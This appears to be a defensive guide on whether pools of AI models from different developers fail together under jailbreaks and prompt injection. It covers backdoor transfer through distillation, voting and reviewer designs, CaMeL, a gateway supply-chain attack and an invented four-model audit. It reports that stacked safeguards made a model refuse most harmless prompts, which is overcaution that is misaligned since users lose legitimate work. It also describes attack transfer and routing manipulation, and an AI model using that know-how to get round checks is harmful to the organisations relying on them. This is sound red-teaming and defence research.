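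This usually requires the teacher and student to have the same base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student chose cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few per cent, up from none out of 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the signal depends largely on internal patterns specific to the teacher's model, so models from another family pick it up less reliably.

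The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained with LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, but not when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One Qwen student chose wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training.

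Other results are more worrying for security. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that unrelated data can transmit abilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. In one case, a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. Two products that acquired the same backdoor could both fail when given the same trigger.

Ordinary text may carry traits between model families better than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which biases passed between families such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT, even after the researchers had removed explicit mentions of them. Filters did not reliably remove a bias even when their designers knew what it was. However, simple measures of the text's meaning could help identify which bias a dataset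 contained.

This is probably more relevant to commercial distillation than the experiments with numbers, since companies want a teacher's answers to a wide range of tasks. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. But these studies tested preferences, abilities and backdoors, so they don't show that a teacher's jailbreak or prompt injection weaknesses pass to its students in the same way.

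### How common is distillation between companies?

Several US companies and agencies reported very large distillation campaigns in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic later attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The last two periods overlap, so adding their totals could count some exchanges twice.

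On 8 September, three US agencies made a broader accusation in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which named six Chinese developers and many of the models they had allegedly used as teachers.

| Developer and models, where named | Some of the alleged teachers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot (Kimi K2, Kimi K3) | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 |
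| Alibaba (Qwen) | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax (M2) | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro |
| StepFun (Step 4) | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus |

If these claims are correct, a buyer who combines models from two of the developers may get two models distilled from Claude, and a buyer who combines one of those models with Claude may get a student and its teacher. Choosing a developer from another country would not remove this link.

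The list warrants some caution because it dates DeepSeek's collection for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy, but the advisory doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives limited support to the claim about Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It says that one illicit distillation case involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos class of models.

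China's Commerce Ministry said that the US accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). But an independent Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' outputs, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

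The importance of distillation is less clear. The US agencies call it the "core" of the accused companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure its role across China's AI industry.

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and says that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) discussed the February accusations alongside the question of where standard industry practice begins. That question matters for deciding whether a company broke the rules, but a student model could acquire its teacher's weaknesses whether or not the distillation was permitted.

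The number of exchanges is a poor guide to this risk, because we can't tell from it how much of the text a developer used or how much other data went into the model. Angell and colleagues made small models noticeably more similar to their teachers with only 52,000 harmless answers. Millions of answers could have a similar effect on a commercial model, or later training could weaken that effect.

Distilled models might also have weaker safeguards than their teachers. Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim fits how the student is trained, which is mainly on answers chosen to pass on useful abilities. If the student's safeguards are weaker, many attacks that work on the teacher may also work on the student, along with others that the teacher would resist. A credible report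 of distillation is therefore a good reason to test that teacher and student early, although it can't provide a transfer rate for the similarity matrix.

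## Deciding where models from different developers help

The benefit of buying from a second developer depends on how the organisation connects the models, so an accurate transfer rate isn't enough to decide whether to buy from one.

### One model or several

An organisation can combine models in four main ways. It can run separate systems on different models, such as one assistant for customers and another for staff. It can keep a fallback model for when the main one fails. It can ask several models the same question and take a vote. Or it can have one model review what another proposes before the system acts on it. How many models an attacker must break depends on whether the attacker wants to cause a harmful action or stop the organisation's work.

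| Arrangement | To cause a harmful action | To stop all work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | One | All |
| Main model with a fallback | One, whichever is running | Both |
| Majority vote of three | Two | Two |
| Reviewer that must approve every action | Both | Either |

A fallback model from another developer helps when the main model visibly stops working. But a model that follows a planted instruction can appear to work normally, and then nothing triggers the switch.

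A fallback model can also add a weak point. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes cascades, which use models in sequence, from routing, in which software picks one of several models for each request. *RerouteGuard* (2026) warns that attackers can manipulate routing to send a request to a less secure model. A fallback model carries a similar risk if an attacker can trigger the switch to it, so it should be about as robust as the main model.

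### Joint failure against any failure

Suppose two systems run on the same model, and 5% of attacks break it. Ignoring chance variation between runs, the same attacks break both systems, so both fail on 5% of attacks.

The organisation then replaces one copy with an equally strong model from another developer, at a transfer rate of 0.6. The share of attacks that beat both systems falls to 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. But the new model is vulnerable to some attacks that the old one resists, so at least one system now fails on 5 + 5 − 3 = 7% of attacks. If the new model is weaker, failing on 15% of attacks, and the transfer rate is 0.8, both systems fail on 4% of attacks and at least one fails on 16%.

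| Second system runs on | Both fail | At least one fails | Systems broken per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 5% | 5% | 10 |
| An equally strong model, transfer rate 0.6 | 3% | 7% | 10 |
| A weaker model, transfer rate 0.8 | 4% | 16% | 20 |

A company with two helplines, either of which can handle urgent calls, should prefer the option with the 3% joint failure rate. If a company's two assistants can both issue refunds from the same account, it should prefer to keep one model, because a thief needs to break only one assistant. Moving both assistants to a more robust model would be better still.

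Operators between these extremes can compare the expected harm per attack. Let J be the harm from losing both systems to one attack and S the harm from losing only one. With the same model in both systems, the expected harm is 0.05J. With the equally strong second model, it is 0.03J + 0.04S, which is lower only if J is more than twice S. With the weaker model, it is 0.04J + 0.12S, which is lower only if J is more than 12 times S.

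When the models are equally strong, the threshold is two at any transfer rate below 1. A lower transfer rate increases both the benefit to operators above the threshold and the harm to those below it.

Using different models helps less against persistent attackers. If someone tries 20 attacks picked independently from the same collection, the chance that at least one attack breaks both systems is 64% when they share a model and 46% when they use two equally strong models. Switching from one model to two also raises the chance of breaking into at least one system from 64% to 77%, or to 97% with the weaker second model.

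Zhang and colleagues' d3 examples showed the same trade-off for ordinary software.

### Voting

Having the models vote seems to avoid this trade-off, since one broken model can't decide the result. How well it works depends on how many attacks break a majority of the models, which pairwise transfer rates don't determine.

Suppose 5% of attacks break each of three models, and every transfer rate is 0.6, so each pair fails together on 3% of attacks. If the same 3% break all three models, a majority vote fails 3% of the time. If instead 1% break all three, and a different 2% break each pair but not the third model, the vote fails 7% of the time, more often than one model alone. Requiring all three to agree before acting would cut harmful actions to between 1% and 3% of attacks, but any one model could then block the work.

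In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested committees of AI judges, which vote on how to score other models' answers. An automated attack succeeded against a single small Gemma judge 73.8% of the time, but much less often against committees of different models.

| Judges | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One Gemma model | 73.8% |
| Committee of three | 39.4% |
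| Committee of five | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% |

In preliminary experiments, committees drawn from one model family gained substantially less than mixed ones. This is some of the most direct evidence for mixing models, but the gain looks larger because the baseline was Gemma, the weakest of the five judges that Maloyan tested individually. The same attack method succeeded 45.7% of the time against GPT-4 and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus, so switching to either would have helped nearly as much as using a committee of three. But the committee of seven did clearly better than any single judge.

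Voting alone can't explain the result for five judges. If the five judges that Maloyan tested individually had formed the committee and failed independently, a majority would have failed about 66% of the time, because three of them failed more than half the time. The actual committee probably had stronger members, or the attacker had tuned the attacks to one judge, which made them less effective against the others. An attacker who can practise against the whole committee might therefore do much better.

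Engineers have also long used voting in ordinary software, running several versions of a program and taking the majority output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a classic experiment on this idea with AI agents. Five agent systems, using 23 models, wrote programs in three languages to the same specification for a missile-defence calculation. The researchers kept the 48 programs that passed an initial screening and ran each on a million test cases.

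At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Majority votes of three programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which had 10,469 failures, over half the total for all 48 programs. Voting made almost no difference at the 95th percentile, where a single program had 429 failures and a group of three had 419.

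Changing the agent system helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same cases in 55% of pairs from different agents and 65% of pairs from the same agent. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, and an ambiguous passage in the specification caused other failures. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across twelve models. Different models wrote more varied code but still failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Both studies examined accidental bugs, so diversity probably helps less against deliberate attacks than their results suggest.

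Votes are also hard to apply to free text, because two good answers rarely match word for word. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that compares how likely each model is to produce a candidate answer. It favours answers that are likely under several models, and declines to answer if there is too little agreement. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the safest s of the k models, where R is a limit the user sets. The user doesn't need to know which models are safe. A lower R makes the system safer but makes it decline to answer more often.

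The guarantee depends on how safe the safest models are on a given prompt. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s models, while some jailbreaks already work across many models. The method also needs each model's probabilities for answers that other models wrote, which not every commercial service provides.

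### Having a second model check the first

A model from a second developer has the clearest potential benefit as a reviewer, because a harmful action then requires both models to fail. Wang (2026) found in *PlanFlip* that reviewers built on the same model as the planner miss more than reviewers built on a different one.

If the reviewer reads the same web page as the first model, the page's author can try to influence both at once. A reviewer that sees only the user's request and the proposed action is harder to influence, although the first model may copy some of the planted text into its proposal.

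A second check can add very little. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards around one small, older model, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. A stack of six safeguards let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for its best member, but combining separate test results for each safeguard would have predicted 47%. The study tested filters and similar safeguards rather than reviewers from another developer, but its results give buyers a good reason to test the assembled system as well as its parts.

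Extra checks also block legitimate work. In the same study, the model refused 8% of a set of harmless prompts without safeguards and 83% with seven. Together, the seven safeguards caused it to refuse 23 of the 100 prompts that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse. A reviewer that rejected most requests would make a company look very secure, but staff would stop using the system.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

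All four arrangements rely on some model resisting the attack. Architectural defences instead assume that a model may fail and restrict what it can do afterwards.

One such design, CaMeL, divides the job between two models. The first receives the user's request but not the emails or web pages involved, and writes a short program that determines which steps the agent may take. The second processes the untrusted material but can't use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program. A planted instruction can still distort a summary but can't add a step such as sending a file to a stranger.

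In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested this design in teams of agents that pass work to one another. They ran 949 prompt injection tests on each of five models, first without CaMeL, then with CaMeL inside each agent, and finally with an extended version that also covers messages between agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
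| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's reduction is much larger than any achieved by adding a second developer's model in TRAP, where requiring an injection to break both GPT-5 and another model removed only 10% to 26% of the successes. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap exists because a second model stops only the attacks that don't transfer to it, while CaMeL blocks a whole class of actions regardless of which attack compromises the model.

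Upgrading from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, without changing developer, would also have eliminated the successful attacks. That result is less dependable because the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 doesn't show it could resist attacks adapted to it.

CaMeL makes agents less useful, mainly because they must commit to a plan before seeing the data. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The extended version lowered it by another 3.2 points. The drops were smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 and 0.85 points.

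Less restrictive measures can also help. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, protected a team of six agents by signing messages between them, checking text entering or leaving each agent, limiting each agent to the tools its job required, and monitoring for unusual communication. Together these measures reduced injection success from 31.2% to 4.2% and increased running time by 4.7%. But Paul and Nandy tested older models against a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapted to the defences would probably succeed more often.

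For prompt injection, an organisation should usually restrict what its agents can do before paying for a second developer's model. CaMeL does less against jailbreaks, because it trusts the user's instructions and the answer itself may be harmful. A reviewer model from another developer can help more there, provided the same jailbreaks don't work on it.

### Shared parts outside the model

Systems with unrelated models can still fail together if they share other software. With CaMeL in each agent, only about nine attacks succeeded, split between an OpenAI model and a Google model, and all of them exploited the same flaw in the framework. One agent passed on text from an untrusted source, and the next agent treated it as an instruction from its user. Changing how the agents exchanged messages fixed this, which switching developers would not have done.

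A shared input filter can hide how much two models' failures overlap. Suppose two models each fail on 60% of attacks, with a transfer rate of 0.7, so they fail together on 42%. If a filter in front of both stops 95% of attacks regardless of type, they fail together on only about 2%, but nearly all of that protection comes from the filter. If an attacker finds a way round it, the joint failure rate returns to 42%. The filter is still worth having, but the organisation should not attribute the low joint failure rate to its choice of developers.

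Shared tools can also link two assistants, for example when both can change the same customer database. Paul and Nandy's limits on tools address this directly, because a compromised agent can't damage the database if it has no write access.

Buying from several developers can introduce a shared component. Many organisations connect to their models through a gateway, a program that sends requests to different providers in a common format. LiteLLM, one of the best known, can call more than 100 models. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) notes that businesses commonly use it to reach providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

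On 21 October 2026, an intruder published a malicious version of LiteLLM. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by the company's engineer Wang (2026), explains that the company had accidentally exposed a key in May and never revoked it. Inside the company's systems, the intruder had mainly looked for access keys to model providers. The malicious version stole users' credentials and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), although no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. An organisation that kept the keys for three developers' models on one infected machine could have had all three stolen at once.

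It was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. The earlier one came through a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process installed automatically, as SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) describes. The number of organizations is an estimate that still needs independent verification. LiteLLM's users had not chosen the scanner, and it would not have appeared in a list of the models they ran.

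None of this was a jailbreak or a prompt injection, and the models' robustness made no difference. Separate gateways and separately stored keys would limit the damage, but they would also reduce the convenience that makes running several developers' models practical.

### What several developers cost

The cost per request depends on the arrangement. Separate systems add almost nothing, because each request still goes to one model. A fallback costs little until the organisation needs it, though someone must keep testing it. A reviewer adds a second model call for every action it checks, and a vote multiplies the calls for each request. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes voting defences that typically generate three to five answers per prompt, all from one model with different random settings. An organisation could therefore pay several times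 as much for a vote without using models from different developers.

Each new developer also brings another contract, set of access keys and update schedule. Staff may have to rewrite instructions that worked on the first model. Testing grows faster than the number of models, because every ordered pair has its own transfer rate. Two models have two rates, three have six and five have 20. Replacing one of the five puts eight of those 20 out of date.

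## Auditing a model pool with a worked example

An organisation can replace many of these assumed figures with measurements by running the same attacks on every model it uses. The audit has eight steps:

1. List each model with its exact version, settings and share of the work.
2. Define the harm and choose a judge to decide whether an attack caused it.
3. Run one set of attacks on all the models.
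4. Record exactly which models each attack breaks.
5. Calculate the similarities, the effective number, the transfer rates and the smallest number of attacks that breaks the whole pool.
6. Test the predictions on attacks that played no part in the calculation.
7. Have testers search for attacks that break several models at once.
8. Repeat the audit when a model or its settings change.

### Before the first attack

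The list should describe each model as the organisation runs it, including its system prompt and exact version. Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 system prompts, and the success rate of attacks against it ranged from 22% to 80%. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful prompt injections from their competition, 30% worked on the version of Kimi K2 that reasons before answering and 35% on the version that doesn't.

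Harm is hard to define. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have led a model to break OpenAI's policy. Such requests are a particular problem when measuring overlap, because nearly every model will answer them and the audit will count each answer as a shared failure.

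Every model also has to get the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack method got 392 tries per request and its rival got one. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. They also gave an old Llama model each harmful request 50 times without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful.

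If the worry is a single message reaching two models at once, the relevant figure is the average chance that both fail on the same try:

P(both fail) = (1/N) Σ p_A(x) p_B(x)

N is the number of attacks, and p_A(x) is the share of tries on which attack x works against model A. An attack that works half the time on each model breaks both on about a quarter of tries. If one success in ten tries were enough, the same attack would almost always count as breaking both. That rule is appropriate when the attacker can keep trying.

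Testers should get each provider's permission first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful material to them often led to account suspensions.

### Four models and 200 attacks

Suppose an organisation divides its work equally among four models. A and B come from one developer, and C and D each come from a different one. Testers try each of 200 attacks ten times on every model, and count a model as broken by an attack if at least five of the ten responses are harmful. The results here are invented.

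| Models that the attack breaks | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 1 |
| A, B and C only | 12 |
| A, C and D only | 1 |
| B, C and D only | 1 |
| A and B only | 3 |
| A and C only | 1 |
| A and D only | 3 |
| B and C only | 2 |
| B and D only | 4 |
| C and D only | 7 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 1 |
| C only | 15 |
| D only | 13 |
| None | 133 |

A and B each fail on 24 attacks (12%), C on 40 (20%) and D on 30 (15%). The next table compares the pairs. The expected overlap is the number of attacks that would succeed against both models if they failed independently. For A and B, it is 0.12 × 0.12 × 200 = 2.9.

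| Pair | Attacks that break both | Expected overlap | Jaccard similarity | Transfer from first to second | Transfer from second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16 | 2.9 | 0.50 | 67% | 67% |
| A and C | 15 | 4.8 | 0.31 | 63% | 38% |
| A and D | 5 | 3.6 | 0.10 | 21% | 17% |
| B and C | 16 | 4.8 | 0.33 | 67% | 40% |
| B and D | 6 | 3.6 | 0.13 | 25% | 20% |
| C and D | 10 | 6.0 | 0.17 | 25% | 33% |

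The Jaccard similarities give an effective number of 2.28, and the transfer rates, which are the better entries for Z, give 1.84. Someone who knew only which developer made each model, and so treated A and B as identical and the rest as completely distinct, would calculate 2.83.

Most of the gap comes from C. C has a different developer from A and B, but it shares about three times as many failures with each of them as would be expected by chance. Of the attacks that break A, 63% also break C, compared with C's ordinary failure rate of 20%. Only 21% of them also break D, which is close to D's ordinary rate of 15%. D is therefore clearly a better backup for A than C is, and C's lineage is worth investigating.

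B adds very little. Without it, the effective number based on transfer rates would fall only from 1.84 to 1.82, and the number of attacks that break every model would rise from one to two.

### What the effective number hides

Fifteen of the 200 attacks break three or more of the models. If failures were independent, the chance that an attack breaks all four would be 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.0004, and the chance that it breaks exactly three would be 0.0105. We would then expect about 2.2 such attacks. Thirteen of the fifteen break A, B and C together, compared with 0.6 expected under independence. An organisation that used those three models to vote on each decision would be badly exposed, and an effective number of 2.28 does not show this.

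One attack breaks all four models, so SAR for the pool is 1/4. If that attack failed when the testers reran it, an attacker would need two attacks and SAR would double to 2/4. Testers should therefore rerun the attacks that break the most models many times before reporting a worst case. They can't tell from the pairwise results whether any attack breaks all four models, because the same overlaps could occur with anywhere from zero to five such attacks. The maximum is five because only five attacks break both A and D.

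The Jaccard score also doesn't show how transfer rates differ by direction. An attack that breaks A has a 63% chance of also breaking C, but an attack that breaks C has only a 38% chance of also breaking A.

### Does the score predict anything?

So far the numbers only describe the 200 attacks. Before running them, the testers should set aside other attacks for a later test, keeping together any that share a template or a request. If they split the attacks at random, rewordings of the same prompt will land on both sides and the test will be too easy.

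They should then write down their predictions and score them. Suppose 20 of the reserved attacks break A, and 12 of those also break C. Predicting the measured transfer rate of 63% for each of the 20 gives an average squared error of 0.24. Predicting C's ordinary rate of 20% gives 0.40, so the transfer rate is more accurate here.

Luck can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Chang and colleagues therefore used half of each model's responses to choose its most effective prompts and the other half to measure their success. If a prompt was chosen because of a few lucky responses, those responses didn't count toward its measured success.

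Reserved attacks show whether the overlap between A and C is stable, but not whether a similarity score could have predicted it before anyone attacked C. A buyer choosing a new model needs to know whether the score can do that, so the auditor has to hold back models as well as attacks. Helm and colleagues did this 200 times for attack success rates, each time fitting their method on 50 models and predicting the results for 29 others.

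To compare the similarity score with developer names and the target's ordinary failure rate, an auditor could adapt Kim and colleagues' analysis of ordinary errors. In that analysis, factors such as company and accuracy explained between 34% and 61% of the variation in how alike two models' errors were, depending on the dataset. The auditor would use similar factors to predict transfer rates, then add the similarity score and check whether predictions for reserved models improve.

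Models from different developers can fail more alike than models from the same developer. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) sorts attacks on five models into a grid of 625 cells by two behavioural measures and reports the Jaccard similarity between the sets of cells where each model failed. The most similar pair was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, at 0.69, while the three pairs of Anthropic models scored 0.48 to 0.55. If each model has an equal share of the pool, the five have an effective number of about 1.6.

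This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can fail in the same cell without failing on the same prompt. The published counts also leave 136 cells unexplained, since they list 193 where at least one model failed and 296 where none did.

A good way to check any score is to try it on a case where the answer is already known. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* built three pools of digit-recognition models. The models in the first pool differed only in their random starting point, those in the second also differed in how they were trained, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. SAR was highest for the third pool, as it should be for the most varied one. The simplest check of this kind for a buyer is to compare a model with itself.

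### How many models make a test?

Four models form six pairs, but the pairs are not independent evidence, because an unusual result for model A would change three of them. The 20 models tested by Angell and colleagues form 190 pairs, and each model appears in 19 of them. Applying ordinary statistical formulas as if these were 190 independent observations would probably give confidence intervals that are much too narrow.

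Economists have the same problem with data on trade between pairs of countries. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) examines a correction that allows for dependence between any two pairs that share a member, and *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) also addresses this problem. Such corrections need a reasonable number of models, not just many pairs.

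A simpler check is to shuffle the models' names in the table of similarity scores, leave the table of transfer rates alone, and see how often the two match at least as well as they did originally. Four models have only 24 possible orders. Even if the original order gives the best match, chance alone would produce that result one time in 24, or about 4%. An audit of four models can measure how much they overlap, but it can hardly show that a similarity score predicts transfer in general.

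### Lenient judges

Suppose a judge recognises a fixed share of real successes, its true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly counts a fixed share of failed attacks as successes, its false positive rate (FPR). Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result is

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. But its labels give success rates of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because it mistakes more failed attacks for successes on the first and misses more successful attacks on the second. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

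Overlap can be even more sensitive to these mistakes, and a lenient judge can make a pool look either less or more diverse than it is. In the four-model example, if the judge wrongly counts the same ten harmless exchanges as successes against every model, the number of attacks that appear to break all four rises from 1 to 11, transfer from A to D rises from 21% to 44%, and the effective number based on Jaccard similarity falls from 2.28 to 1.87. If the ten mistakes are instead on different attacks for each model, transfer from A to D falls from 21% to 15%.

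*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four automated judges against human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. The test was hard because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most obvious refusals. But flagged responses are the ones that determine an overlap score. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

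Adding judges is not a reliable fix. The judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer, and when all the others were wrong about a response, the remaining one tended to be wrong too. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request and multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirm.

That correction works for a single model's rate, but people have to read the responses to find out which attacks two models really share. The example has only 118 successes across the four models, so two people could check them all. They could also check a sample of apparent failures for successes the judge missed.

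### Too few successes

Only 24 of the 200 attacks broke A, and A's transfer rates are calculated from those 24. If the attacks are independent, the 95% interval for transfer is about 43% to 79% from A to C and 9% to 40% from A to D. This is enough data to say that D is probably the better backup, but too little to estimate a joint failure rate precisely. One of the 200 attacks broke all four models, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.8%.

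Narrowing an interval to about ten percentage points either way takes around 100 successful attacks. That means running more than 800 attacks on A, which fails 12% of the time, and 10,000 on a model that fails 1% of the time. For the second model, recruiting better attackers may be cheaper than running more prompts.

Running the prompts is often cheap. Helm and colleagues made about 1.5 million model calls for their defence-transfer experiment and spent roughly $1,000. At that price, the 8,000 responses in the example would cost about $5. Larger models and agents that carry out long tasks cost far more, as does paying people to check the results.

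The attacks may also be less independent than they seem. Suppose the twelve that break exactly A, B and C are rewordings of one prompt. Counting them once raises the effective number from 2.28 to 2.69 and leaves only four attacks that break three or more models. It also cuts the similarity between A and C, which had looked suspicious, from 0.31 to 0.11.

An auditor should report both counts. Twelve working versions suggest that the weakness is easy to hit, while counting them as one reflects how many separate weaknesses the testers found. The auditor should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related attacks instead of individual prompts.

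### Attacks tuned to one model

Fifteen attacks in the example break only C. C may be the weakest model, or the testers may have developed more of their attacks on it. An auditor can't distinguish these explanations from a table of results unless it also records where each attack came from.

The prompt injection competition shows how much the mix of attacks can matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate by a wide margin when participants chose their own targets. When Dziemian and colleagues pooled successful attacks on all the models and reran them, Gemini had only the third-highest rate, at 45%, behind Qwen3 VL at 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%.

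Choosing the attacks that work best on one model and then trying them on the rest creates a similar bias. Chang and colleagues found that when one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on about a quarter of models from a separate pretraining run on the same data. An auditor should develop roughly equal numbers of attacks on each model, add some from models outside the pool, and report transfer separately for each source.

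### Attackers who adapt to the whole pool

A fixed collection tests models only against existing attacks. Someone who wants to disable all four models can look for better attacks, and in the example they would start with twelve that already work on every model except D.

An audit that misses a better attack will overstate SAR. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture* allowed one of its automated searches up to 60,000 queries for each harmful request, but the paper notes that no efficient search can guarantee coming within a fixed fraction of the best available attack unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable can be solved efficiently.

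A practical alternative is to measure effort. The auditor could give skilled testers access to all four models and a fixed time to find one attack that breaks every model, then give a comparable team the same time to break the most robust model alone. If both teams need about the same effort, the other three models add almost no protection against this kind of attacker. If breaking the whole pool takes ten times as long, the diversity helps, even though the pool can still fail.

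The rules for this exercise need to define what counts as one attack. A document with two injections, each effective on different models, should count as one attack because the organisation receives it as a single document.

### Repeating the audit

A provider may change one of the four models without changing its name, so the audit should use fixed versions where providers offer them. This helps only until the provider withdraws the fixed version, and Helm and colleagues note that some of the versions they tested are already unavailable.

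A small set of prompts can reveal some unannounced changes to a model. Chang and colleagues recorded how often each prompt worked on their models and used the pattern to identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from. They were right every time with all 3,211 prompts and 98% of the time with 50 chosen at random. They tested this only on models that had received the same safety training with the examples in a different order. A changed pattern could therefore mean a new base model, new fine-tuning or a new filter, but any of these is a reason to run the full audit again.

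The attacks need updating as well, partly because developers may have trained their models to resist the old ones. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter. Each new audit should include fresh attacks and report their results separately from those of the old attacks.
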